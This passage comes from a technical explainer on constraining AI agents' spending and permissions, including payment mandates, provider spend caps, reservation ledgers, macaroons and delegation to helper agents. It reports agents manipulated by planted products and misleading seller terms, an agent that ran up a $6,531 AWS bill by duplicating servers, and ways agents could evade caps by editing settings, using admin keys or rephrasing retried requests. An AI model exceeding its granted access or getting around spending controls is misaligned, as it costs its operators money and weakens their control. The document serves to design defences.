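| Virtual card | The issuer | The issuer | The manager, through the issuer | Amount, merchant and category |
| Variable recurring payment | The bank | The bank | The manager, with a new consent | Amount and recipient |
| AP2 | The credential provider, and possibly the card network | Not assigned | The manager, with a new open mandate | Amount and recipient; the merchant checks the order separately |
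| Spending permission | The smart contract | The smart contract | Whoever holds the account's key | Amount only |

### Payment tokens from Stripe, Visa and Mastercard

Payment companies also offer agents tokens that stand in for a card number. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe introduced a protocol for purchases in ChatGPT. It uses a *shared payment token*, which works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until an expiry time. Stripe can enforce all three limits without trusting the agent. But the maximum applies to each token, so seven $30 tokens allow $210 of spending unless the company that requests them tracks and limits the total.

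Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, build on the tokens that card networks already use for phone payments. Each ties a token to a particular agent, so the network and the issuer can distinguish the agent's purchases from the cardholder's. Visa lets cardholders set spending limits and conditions. The issuer still approves or declines each payment, so it can apply its usual card controls.

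### The wrong purchase within the right limit

Suppose the agent misreads a reference number and buys the delivery note for the wrong shipment. The price is $30, the merchant is the archive, the date is 20 October and the agent has spent $180 in total. All four payment systems would allow the purchase, and they would do the same if every document the agent bought were the wrong one.

Tests of AP2 have produced purchases and recommendations that broke no rule but went against the user's wishes. For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the protocol's first version and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary runs, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. In another ten runs, a dishonest seller had planted a product, and the agent ranked it first every time. In six of those runs, the choice clearly contradicted the user's stated preferences.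 The mandates remained valid in every run. The experiment was small, with one model and one shopping request. It measured rankings rather than purchases, and that version of AP2 still required the user to approve the cart, so an attentive user could have refused.

Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 on a testbed they built themselves. In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50. The seller's misleading terms made an extra $30 look like a normal allowance, and the user approved an open mandate with an $80 maximum. The agent then bought the camera for $80, signing a purchase that complied with the mandate. The demonstration shows that such a purchase is possible, but not how often it would happen in a real deployment.

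The $80 limit was enforced, but it wasn't the limit the user had asked for. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, flag any mandate that doesn't restrict who receives the money, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. The last check requires a reliable record of the user's limit. The manager could type "$30 per document" into the trusted surface herself, so that the number never passes through the agent.

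AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from manipulating agents. It doesn't claim that AP2 prevents bad choices, but argues that constraints still strictly limit the damage. For direct spending, this is right as long as someone enforces the budget. The invoice agent can then waste $200 on useless documents, but not $2,000.

The other reply is that signed records settle disputes afterwards. If the manager disputes a charge, the parties can combine AP2's mandates and receipts to establish what she approved, what the archive offered and what the agent signed. AP2 leaves it to others to set the dispute procedure and decide how long companies must keep these records.

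Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a dispute that ordinary records can't settle. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All these records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. AP2 would help if the user had never signed a mandate, because a retailer that followed the protocol would refuse the order. But if she had signed an open mandate for shirts under $30 and only told the agent in conversation not to buy yet, the signed records would count against her.

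They would also count against the user who wanted a $50 camera. Her signature is on a mandate for up to $80, and her original request isn't part of the signed evidence. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider keep the original request and the limits derived from it, and that the user approve those limits before the agent starts. A bill introduced in the US Senate in July, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across the different companies' systems.

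Even a successful dispute recovers only the purchase price. If the agent posted a $480 correction based on the wrong delivery note, a $30 refund from the archive leaves the ledger wrong. The company still has to find and reverse every correction based on that note.

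## Limiting what an agent may compute

The mandate lets the invoice agent spend $40 on model calls. This limit is harder to enforce than the $200 limit for documents, because the archive quotes a price before the agent orders, whereas the cost of a model call depends on how much the model writes, which nobody knows until it finishes.

### What to count

Model providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word. They charge for the tokens the model reads (input) and, usually at a higher price, for those it writes (output). At each step, the agent's software typically sends the model everything so far, including every invoice it has opened, so the company pays for the same text again and again. If each step adds *k* tokens, *n* steps send

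*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

input tokens. With 2,000 new tokens per step, 10 steps send 110,000 tokens and 100 steps send 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. Providers offer a discount on repeated text, which reduces the cost but not the number of tokens.

A limit on steps is therefore only a rough limit on money. The company could also count other things:

- **Tool calls.** Each may carry a fee, and its result adds to the text the model has to read.
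- **Running time.** This catches an agent that is stuck, but 20 agents can spend a lot in an hour.
- **Processor hours.** These matter if the agent can rent servers, which keep costing money after the agent stops.
- **Money.** This covers everything, but the figure often arrives late.

An agent service's default settings may not limit every kind of computing use. AgentCore, which Amazon's cloud business AWS offers for running agents, stops a run by default after 75 steps or one hour. According to AWS, it has no default limit on tokens.

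### Where to count it

| Where the limit sits | What it can count | What it misses | Could the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | Its steps, tool calls and tokens | Anything other programs do | Yes, if it can edit its code or settings |
| A gateway between the agent and its models and tools | Everything that passes through | Requests that take another route | Only with the gateway's administrator credential |
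| The model provider | Tokens and money for model calls | Servers, documents and other providers | Only with an administrator's key or login |
| The cloud account | Money for servers, storage and other cloud services | Services that bill separately | Yes, if its permissions cover budgets |

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends putting cost controls outside the agent's loop, so that nobody can bypass them by manipulating the prompt, and checking the budget before each call instead of sending an alert afterwards. A gateway can do both. The one described in AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) can limit each user's requests, tokens and connection time across all the agents, models and tools behind it.

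A provider's spending cap is secure from an agent only while the agent has no access to the administrator's credentials. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents a single request that deletes an organization's hard limit, and any program with an admin key can send it. Anthropic lets its Enterprise customers create keys that can read spend limits but not change them, which is enough for a program that only reports on spending.

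### Hard caps and alerts

A *hard cap* makes further requests fail, while an alert only notifies someone. The main providers offer the following:

| Limit | What happens when spending reaches it | How late the count can be | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Requests fail with error 429 | "Not instantaneous", with no figure | Anyone who may manage the organization's or project's settings |
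| Anthropic spend limit | Requests fail with error 400, or 429 at the cap Anthropic sets | No figure | The customer, up to Anthropic's cap |
| Google project cap for the Gemini API | Requests stop | About 10 minutes | The project's editors, owners and admins |
| Google Cloud spend cap | New requests to one chosen service stop; those in progress finish | Not instant, with no figure | Anyone with permission to configure spend caps |
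| AWS Budgets | An alert, plus any action the customer has set up | Updates typically 8 to 12 hours apart | Users with permission to edit budgets |

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes alerts and hard limits as separate controls, so a manager who enters $40 also has to turn on enforcement. The thread *Project limits not being respected* on OpenAI's forum shows why she should test whether the limit stops requests. A customer set a project's budget to $1 and could still make requests after receiving a warning email. OpenAI's support staff then confirmed that project limits were no longer hard limits. The current documentation offers hard limits for projects again.

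Some caps are less reliable for agents than for ordinary requests. *Rate limits*, from Anthropic, warns that a limit on an account's default workspace might not count or stop sessions of Managed Agents, Anthropic's agent-hosting service, though the organization-wide limit covers them. Google's *Billing* says that agent sessions and other long-running tasks may exceed a project's cap.

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caps reset each month. That suits a job ending on 31 October if the agent has a project or workspace to itself. The time zone can still matter, because when a customer reaches the monthly cap set by Anthropic itself, access returns at midnight UTC, which is 8 p.m. on 31 October in New York. If the manager's $40 cap resets then too, the agent can spend another $40 in the last four hours of the job.

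Lifting a cap can also do more than she intends. Suppose the agent reaches a Google Cloud cap on 20 October and she lifts it to let the agent finish one invoice. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the cap won't trigger again that month unless she also raises the amount.

### How far spending can pass the cap

Let *C* be the cap, *r* the rate of spending and *d* the delay before the system counts it. The system stops the agent when the spending it knows about reaches *C*. By then its information is *d* minutes old, and the agent has spent another *r* × *d*. Total spending can therefore reach

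*C* + *r* × *d*

Suppose 20 copies of the invoice agent work in parallel under one $40 cap, each spending $0.60 a minute. Together they spend $12 a minute and reach $40 after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. With a delay of 10 minutes, they continue until 13 minutes and 20 seconds, by which time they have spent

$40 + $12 × 10 = $160

If calls in progress can finish after the stop, their remaining cost is added to the total. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says customers are responsible for what they spend during the delay before the stop.

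The extra $120 doesn't depend on the cap, so even a $1 cap would allow $121 of spending. Google Cloud advises setting a cap slightly below the real limit, which works when spending is slower. A single agent spending $0.60 a minute can overshoot by $6, so a $34 cap keeps it within $40.

A company can also limit the rate of spending. To keep the overshoot below $4 with a 10-minute delay, the agents together would have to spend less than $0.40 a minute, which is too slow for even one of them. The remaining option is to count the money before the agent spends it.

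### Reserving the cost before each call

A gateway that handles all the model calls can reserve money for each one in advance:

1. It calculates the most the call can cost, from the length of the input and a ceiling on the length of the output.
2. It adds this to the money already spent and the money reserved for other calls. If the sum exceeds $40, it refuses the call. Otherwise it reserves the amount, in the same indivisible step, so that two calls can't claim the same dollar.
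3. When the call ends, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost.

This keeps spending within $40 for the same reason that the single-use payment cards in the previous section limit spending. The gateway keeps its own count, so the provider's delay no longer matters.

Reserving the maximum cost of each call leaves some of the budget idle. Suppose input costs $5 per million tokens and output costs $25, and a typical call has 20,000 tokens of input and an output ceiling of 16,000. The gateway reserves $0.50, with $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output. If the model writes only 2,000 tokens, the call costs $0.15. A single agent has to stop once less than $0.50 remains, so it leaves at most that much unused.

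Twenty agents working at once reserve $10 for calls that will cost $3. The gateway first refuses a call when the agents have spent $30.15 of the $40 cap, because the 19 calls still in progress hold another $9.50. If the company's software treats that refusal as the end of the job, the 19 calls bring the total to $33 and $7 remains unused. If the refused agent waits instead, the other calls finish and release most of their reservations. The agents can then use nearly all of the $40, but fewer of them can work at the same time as the remaining budget shrinks.

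Lowering the output ceiling to 4,000 tokens reduces the reservation to $0.20, but a longer answer will be cut off, and the company still pays for the part the model wrote.

Reservations are harder to apply to a rented server, which has no maximum cost until someone limits how long it may run. The gateway could reserve the price of six hours, for example, but something other than the agent would then have to shut the server down after that time.

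### The DN42 bill

In May 2026, an agent ran up an AWS bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by the network engineer Lan Tian (2026), describes the incident. DN42 is a hobbyists' network that runs mostly on small rented servers. According to InfoQ (2026), the operator gave the agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning the network. The agent chose to use five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other equipment. It then ran its setup template repeatedly, which created duplicates of everything. The operator noticed when AWS charged their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

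Logan Kelly observes on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that a cap on model calls wouldn't have helped, because the money went on servers, not the model. The agent needed a limit on the servers it could create. AWS could have enforced one from the first request by refusing large machines or more than a certain number.

An AWS budget might have saved only about half of the money. If the bill grew evenly over 24 hours, the agent spent about $4.54 a minute. With a $100 budget and 12 hours between updates, the formula gives

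$100 + $4.54 × 720 ≈ $3,370

and even then the company would need an automatic action, since an alert doesn't stop anything. Such actions can also fail. If a budget action stops a server that belongs to an automatically scaled group, AWS warns, the scaling system restarts or replaces it.

It's hard to know how common such bills are. Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026) quotes Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, who had seen mistakes "in the millions". At the time, Databricks was launching a product to prevent such mistakes.

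### Do agents know what a task will cost?

An agent that could tell early that a $40 budget wouldn't be enough could stop or ask for more before wasting the money. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested five models for this ability in four environments: box-pushing puzzles, questions that require several searches, software bugs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

The researchers first recorded each model doing the tasks with no budget constraint. Then they replayed each recording up to a given step and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible within the budget. Asking afterwards kept the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the task, but the experiment therefore didn't test agents managing a budget as they worked.

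Models that completed more tasks weren't reliably better at estimating. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 75.8%, but only 23.1% of its ranges contained the true figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71.1% of the time, and 36.5% of its ranges were right. Lin and colleagues report an overall correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness, but this is a little hard to interpret because they describe budget awareness in one place as the accuracy of the ranges and in another as the ability to predict success.

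In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They tended to identify failure only in the last fifth of the run.

Even though these warnings came late, stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant had the largest savings but also the most false alarms, at 6.6% of the steps tested in successful runs. Opus rarely gave a false alarm but flagged only 62 of its 169 failed runs, so the other 107 would have continued until something else stopped them. Anthropic has since released successors to both Claude models, and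 these may do better.

### Showing an agent its budget

An agent may manage a budget better if it can see how much is left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave search agents a running count of the tool calls they had used and those remaining. On a set of difficult web searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% correctly with the count and a budget of 10 calls per tool. Without the count, it needed a budget of 100 calls per tool to reach 12.6%. The agent with the count cost 31.3% less per question.

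Besides making agents thriftier, the count kept them searching when budgets were larger. They answered more questions than agents without it, which often stopped early. An invoice agent that sees $25 left might likewise spend it on extra checks.

In these tests, a separate rule also ended the run when a tool's budget ran out, so the agents could see the limit but couldn't exceed it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tested whether agents would keep to a budget by themselves. They told two small models their total and remaining budget at every turn, but the models still struggled to complete tasks within it. Training that penalized overspending helped considerably, even with budgets the models hadn't seen. A fixed penalty for any overspending generally produced the best compliance. Training only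 makes overspending less likely, so preventing it entirely still requires an outside check.

The invoice agent should have both, and the balance it sees should come from the gateway's own count. If the agent's software ignores reservations, it may show $5 when only $1 is available, and the agent will plan work it can't finish.

### Stopping without leaving a mess

Suppose the agent finds a $450 ledger entry that should be $405. It reverses the entry, but before it can post the correct one, a model call fails because the agent has spent its $40. The cap has worked, but the accounts are worse than before because the ledger now has no entry for that invoice.

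Stopping an agent can also interrupt other work. When a prepaid Gemini balance reaches zero, Google stops every key in every project on that billing account. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* describes a more drastic method, which shuts down all of a project's cloud services when it reaches its budget. In *Runaway Agent Issue*, a GitHub complaint about AgentCore, a user reports stopping a looping agent by withdrawing the permissions of the role it ran under. This took effect within about a minute, but it also broke every other session that used the role. Giving the invoice job its own project, balance and role would confine the damage to that job.

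The company can also set aside some money for finishing work in progress. In Lamb and colleagues' coding tasks, even the action that declares a task complete uses up budget. If the invoice agent needs two more calls to finish its current invoice, and each could cost $0.50, it should start no new invoices once spending and reservations reach $39. Twenty agents would need a reserve of $20, half the budget. Limiting each of these last calls to 1,000 tokens of output reduces its maximum cost to $0.125 and the total reserve to $5.

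This reserve also needs enforcement, since an agent that estimates it is nearly finished may spend the money on one more invoice. At $35, the gateway could block the tool that opens new invoices but still allow the calls that finish a correction. AWS suggests slowing agents down as they approach a limit. That reduces *r* in the overshoot formula and gives someone time to react, but it doesn't reserve money for the last steps.

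The agent's software also has to recognize why a call failed. OpenAI and Anthropic both return error 429 when an agent sends requests too fast and when it reaches some spending caps. In the first case the agent should wait and try again, but in the second, retrying is useless until the limit changes or resets. Each provider includes a more specific code that distinguishes the two cases. Software that checks only for 429 may keep retrying until the end of the month.

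Some stops will still come without warning, so the safest design ensures that a stop at any moment does little harm. The accounting server can accept the reversal and the new entry as a single transaction that posts both or neither. The agent's software can save a *checkpoint* after each invoice, recording that invoice's status and the evidence for any correction. If the money runs out, the next run starts from the last checkpoint and repeats at most one invoice.

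Checkpoints can also make the $40 last longer, because a new run can start from a short record instead of the whole conversation. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, one run of 100 steps sends 10.1 million input tokens, while ten runs of 10 steps send 1.1 million, plus whatever the saved records add.

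## Sharing limits among several agents

Suppose an agent reconciling 1,200 invoices starts two helper agents, one to compare August's invoices with the purchase orders and one to buy missing delivery notes from the archive. Each helper needs some of the invoice agent's authority, and the manager wants the three agents combined to stay within her mandate.

Giving each agent its own spending cap raises the total they can spend, but giving each the same read permission doesn't expand what they can read. For example, if two agents can each read only August's invoices and spend up to $200, together they can still read only August's invoices but can spend up to $400.

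### Narrowing a credential without asking the issuer

*Attenuation* means passing on a credential in a form that allows less than the original. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that any holder can attenuate. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called *caveats*, and a signature.

The signature comes from a *keyed hash*, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Let *H*(key, message) be this function and *K* a secret root key that only the accounting server has. A chain of two restrictions works as follows:

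1. **Creation.** The server picks a random identifier, *id*, and computes *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, *id*).
2. **First restriction.** The server adds the caveat *c*₁, "issued from July to September", and computes *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁). It gives the invoice agent *id*, *c*₁ and *s*₁.
3. **Second restriction.** The invoice agent adds *c*₂, "operation is read", and computes *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, *c*₂). It gives the helper *id*, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *s*₂.

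Each signature is the key for the next one, and a macaroon contains only the latest signature. When the helper makes a request, the accounting server recomputes the chain from *K*. It accepts the request only if the result matches *s*₂ and the request satisfies both caveats.

Suppose the helper wants to post corrections, so it deletes *c*₂. It needs *s*₁, the signature for the shorter list, but it has only *s*₂ and can't run the hash backwards. If it sends *s*₂ with the shorter list, the signatures don't match and the server refuses. The helper can add the caveat "operation is write", but then every request would have to be both a read and a write, so none would pass. It can still add a useful restriction, such as a limit to one supplier, and give the result to a helper of its own.

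The server also refuses a request if the macaroon contains a caveat it doesn't recognize. In Birgisson and colleagues' verification procedure, the server lists the caveats that hold for the request and refuses any macaroon with a caveat that isn't on the list.

An agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting the server that issued it. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use macaroons for groups of agents because existing adaptations of identity tokens contact a central identity service at every handover. A macaroon's signatures don't help anyone choose the right restrictions. *CAPMAS* chooses them by comparing the wording of a request with the available permissions, but Veski and colleagues consider it infeasible to find the minimum permissions for every possible request. If a permission is too broad, a helper agent can use all of it, although it can't widen it further.

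Checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with that key could create macaroons with no caveats. So only the accounting server can check the macaroons it issues, and the archive would have to issue its own. Birgisson and colleagues also describe a public-key version that other services could check, but it is much slower. On their test server, a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds and an ordinary public-key signature took 458 microseconds.

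### Asking the issuer for a narrower token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) specifies a different method. The invoice agent sends the authorization server a token that represents the manager and, optionally, one that represents the helper. The agent also lists the scope it is requesting and the service the helper will use. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token for the helper.

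With *impersonation*, the new token names only the manager, and the accounting server can't distinguish the helper from her. With *delegation*, the token also names whoever is acting for her. The relevant part of the helper's token could look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "accounts-manager",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "august-helper",
    "act": {"sub": "invoice-agent"}
  }
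}
```

The manager authorized the work, the August helper is using her authority, and the invoice agent held it previously. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* proposes common rules for these fields because systems currently represent actors in different ways.

This chain is a record and doesn't limit anything by itself. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, June 2026 draft) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. The May version adds that earlier actors are included only for information.

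The standard also lets the authorization server narrow the helper's token but leaves the decision to local policy. McGuinness's draft on missions is stricter. Its ban on widening also applies to helpers' tokens, and a permission with no delegation policy can't go to a helper. In the draft's third-quarter example, agents may pass the permission to read invoices down through two levels of helpers, but nobody may pass on the permission to post ledger entries.

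Revoking the invoice agent's token doesn't necessarily stop its helpers. The standard by Jones and colleagues treats each token exchange as a single event that creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. An implementation can pass a revocation on to the helpers' tokens, but it doesn't have to. Short lifetimes limit how long those tokens keep working after a revocation, and the new token in the standard's example lasts one minute.

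| | Macaroon | Exchanged token |
|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it | Any holder | The authorization server |
| Contact needed to narrow it | None | A request to the authorization server |
| Who can check it | The service that issued it | For a signed token, any service with the issuer's public key |
| Record of who passed it on | None, unless a holder adds one | An optional chain of actors |
| How to end all the helpers' access | Delete the root key | Revoke every token, or wait for them to expire |
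| How to end one helper's access | Expiry, a list of refused macaroons, or a required proof | Revoke that helper's token, or wait for it to expire |

The proof required in the last row comes from what Birgisson and colleagues call a *third-party caveat*. The invoice agent could add the caveat "the company's job register confirms that this helper is still active". The helper then needs a fresh proof from the register, perhaps one that lasts a minute, and it loses access soon after the register stops issuing proofs. The invoice agent can narrow the macaroon offline, but the helper then depends on the register to use it.

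A helper agent may work on several jobs, such as invoices and payroll. VERA, a system described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent line of authorization remains valid. The helper could then continue with payroll after the invoice job ends.

### Why narrowing doesn't protect a total

Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item. It delegates to two purchasing agents, allowing each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two items.

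Checking each credential separately can't detect this overspending, because neither helper has more authority than the original agent. McGuinness's constraint on amounts can't detect it either, because it caps each action. If an agent with a budget of *B* gives *n* helpers a limit of *B* each, they can spend *n* × *B* in total. With a $200 budget and five helpers, that is $1,000. Even if each helper's limit is half the budget, they can still spend $500.

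Macaroons make the problem harder to detect, because the invoice agent can create any number of copies without any record at the archive. But all the copies begin with the same identifier. If the archive keeps one running total of all purchases made under that identifier, the $200 cap holds however many helpers there are.

Retries cause the same problem with only one agent. If a $30 order times out and the helper repeats it, the archive may complete both orders, even though each was for an allowed amount.

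### Reserve, act, then confirm or release

Zhou and Zhang's remedy is to reserve part of the shared limit before acting, as the gateway in the previous section does for model calls. They also recommend an identifier that stays the same when an agent repeats an operation. Suppose the company keeps a ledger outside the agents, where *B* is the cap, *S* the amount spent and *R* the amount reserved. A purchase costing at most *a* would go like this:

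1. **Name the operation.** The helper's software gives the purchase an identifier, *e*, before the first attempt.
2. **Check and reserve.** If the ledger already has a record of *e*, it returns that record and reserves nothing more. Otherwise it checks that the authorization is still valid and that *S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *B*. If so, it adds *a* to *R* and records *e* as pending. The whole step is indivisible.
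3. **Act.** The software sends the order to the archive along with *e*.
4. **Confirm or release.** If the archive confirms the purchase, the ledger subtracts *a* from *R* and adds the actual price to *S*. If the archive reports that the purchase failed, the ledger only subtracts *a* from *R*.
5. **Wait if the outcome is unknown.** If no answer arrives, the reservation stays. The software can ask the archive about *e*, or send the same order again with the same *e*.

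The ledger keeps *S* + *R* at or below *B*, so actual spending stays within the cap as long as every purchase goes through the ledger, the archive never charges more than *a*, and the archive carries out at most one purchase per identifier.

Here is how it works when the agents have already spent $150 of the $200 and two helpers each want a $30 document:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
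| Start | $150 | $0 | $50 |
| Helper A reserves $30 | $150 | $30 | $20 |
| Helper B requests $30 and the ledger refuses | $150 | $30 | $20 |
| Helper A's order times out | $150 | $30 | $20 |
| The archive reports that A's order never arrived | $150 | $0 | $50 |
| Helper B tries again and reserves $30 | $150 | $30 | $20 |
| The archive confirms B's purchase | $180 | $0 | $20 |

If the ledger had released A's money as soon as the order timed out, B could have bought its document while A's order was still going through, and the agents would have spent $210. But if the ledger holds the money and the archive never reports the outcome, neither agent can spend the $30. Zhou and Zhang identify this as an unsolved coordination problem when several agents share a limit.

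The ledger's next step depends on the archive. If the archive can cancel orders, the company may be able to stop a pending purchase. If it detects duplicates, the helper can safely repeat the order, but this doesn't necessarily show whether the original went through. If it reports an order's status, the report shows whether the original went through, and the ledger can settle the reservation. An archive may offer only one or two of these services.

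### When the agent changes its request

Ordinary software repeats a failed request exactly, so it can easily reuse the request's identifier, but a language model may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent might change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool, and the new attempt would lose the original identifier.

Suppose the helper's order for a delivery note times out. The helper then finds the same note under the shipment number and orders it again with a new identifier. The archive has no basis for treating the second order as a duplicate, so the company may pay for the document twice.

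The spending cap still holds, because the original $30 is still reserved and the new order needs another $30. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the new order would fail because the agents may buy only one item and the ledger has already reserved it. If the helper instead switches to another archive that keeps its own count, neither the identifier nor the cap offers any protection.

The company could base the identifier on the purchase's purpose, such as "delivery evidence for invoice INV-2291". The ledger would then treat a second order for that purpose as a repeat, even one placed with another archive. This would sometimes block a purchase the agent needs, for example when one invoice covers two deliveries. The agent would also have to label its purchases correctly, and a confused agent could label the second one with a different invoice.

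A refund can correct a duplicate purchase, but it can't recall any confidential shipping details the helper sent to the second archive.

### Giving each helper its own share

The company can also divide the budget before the helpers start. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that does this when one agent hands work to another. A budget can cover model tokens, tool calls and dollars. If the invoice agent has $40 for model calls and gives a helper $15, the library reduces the invoice agent's budget to $25, so the two agents can't both spend the same $15. If an agent has a limit on something, its helper must have one too.

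An early release, version 0.0.3, accepted negative amounts. With a $40 budget, an agent could give a helper −$60 and have

$40 − (−$60) = $100

left for itself. The two budgets still add up to $40, so a check of the sum would find nothing wrong. But a helper can't spend a negative amount, while its parent can spend the full $100. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and at least zero. It also fixed another error, in which the code that runs the agents ignored an exhausted dollar budget.

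The library counts tokens and tool calls itself but has no record of model prices, so the company's own application has to report the dollar amounts. If it never reports any spending, a dollar budget has no effect. Sikaroudi's experiments tested whether an airline agent obtained a customer's consent before making changes, not how well split budgets work among several agents.

Separate shares are simpler to enforce than a shared total. The manager could give five helpers a $40 prepaid card each, and the card issuer would enforce all five limits without the helpers having to communicate. But small amounts go unused. If documents cost $30 each, every helper can buy one and has $10 left, so the group buys five documents, when a shared $200 would buy six. A helper that needs two documents also has to stop after one, even if another helper needs none.

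### Limits along a chain and on combinations

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) combines narrower permissions with budgets that carry over from one agent to the next. A gateway between the agents and their tools stores the session's history and checks every request against it. Muruaga proves two results about this design, but neither alone solves the problem of the two helpers.

One concerns the damage an agent can do, which Muruaga calls its *blast radius*. The company gives every resource a score from 0 to 1 for how much harm its misuse could cause. It also gives each agent a ceiling. An agent can reach a resource only if its permissions cover it and

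score ≤ ceiling − budget already used

A helper agent has only the permissions that both its parent and its own role allow, so it can never reach a resource that its parent couldn't. Its budget ceiling can't be higher than its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against it.

Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.88 for a production database, 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.40 for a shared team document. By default, each handover multiplies the ceiling by 0.7. If the invoice agent starts with a ceiling of 1 and no agent has used any budget, its helper has a ceiling of 0.7 and can't open the database or the customer record. The helper's own helper has a ceiling of 0.49 and can still open the team document.

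The proof compares each agent only with its parent, so two helpers with ceilings of 0.7 each satisfy its condition even though these add up to 1.4. The gateway would also have to charge both helpers to one shared budget to protect the total. Muruaga tested 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers, and all had the expected outcome.

The other result concerns harmful combinations of permitted actions. The company may allow its agents to read suppliers' bank details and to send outside email, but not both in the same session, so it puts this pair on a list. After one agent reads bank details, the gateway refuses every outside email for the rest of the session.

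Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can then produce a prohibited outcome, under these assumptions:

- Every prohibited outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list.
- The gateway considers requests one at a time.
- The list doesn't change during the session.

The proof is that an agent can complete a listed pair only by taking the second action when the first is already in the history, and the gateway refuses that request. The gateway must consider requests one at a time for the same reason that the spending ledger needs an indivisible step. Otherwise one helper could read the bank details while another sent an email, and the gateway might approve both before recording either.

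The list also has to be complete. On a set of 544 simulated data thefts, the full list blocked every attack. After Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of them succeeded. The protection also interfered with legitimate work. In another set of tests, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 when nobody could. All the tests used synthetic benchmarks.

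The result doesn't cover spending. Forty $480 corrections are forty actions of the same type, so no banned pair appears. A separate limit on the number of irreversible actions can help. In one test with a maximum of two, it stopped a third transfer. But Muruaga leaves checks on call details, such as the amount, to other systems.

The history also restarts with each session. Muruaga acknowledges that an agent can get past the rule if it reads bank details in one session and sends an email in the next. If the company restarts the invoice agent every night from a saved checkpoint, the checkpoint could contain bank details, but the new session's history would not show that anyone had read them.

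### Several providers and payment methods

A shared total needs a counter that covers all spending, and the invoice job may not have one. Suppose the agents pay one archive by card and another by bank transfer, and use models from two providers. The manager wants to cap the whole job at $240. The card issuer, the bank and the two model providers each count only the spending that goes through them, so a $240 cap at each would allow $960 in total.

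She can avoid this by choosing caps that add up to $240, such as $100 for each archive and $20 for each model provider. The providers don't have to exchange information, and total spending stays within $240 as long as each enforces its own cap. But if all the missing documents turn out to be in the archive that takes bank transfers, the agents can buy only three at $30, and the $100 on the card goes unused.

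The manager could then move $60 from the card to the bank limit. She has to lower the card's cap first, check that no pending purchase still depends on the old cap, and then raise the bank limit. If something fails halfway, the $60 is temporarily unavailable. If she raises the bank limit first, the agents can spend the same $60 in both places.

Alternatively, the company could put its own ledger in front of all four providers and have it reserve money before every purchase and model call. The ledger would have to convert everything into one currency. Suppose a document costs £30 and the ledger reserves $39, at $1.30 to the pound. If the rate is $1.35 when the bank settles the payment, the document costs $40.50. The ledger would therefore have to reserve a little extra for each purchase in pounds.

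A system for sharing a budget among agents also has to work with whatever each provider can report. Zhou and Zhang leave open which guarantees are possible when services differ in whether they can cancel a request, detect a duplicate or confirm an outcome. If an archive reports nothing until its monthly statement, one timed-out order can keep part of the shared budget reserved for weeks.

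## How agents respond when a limit blocks them

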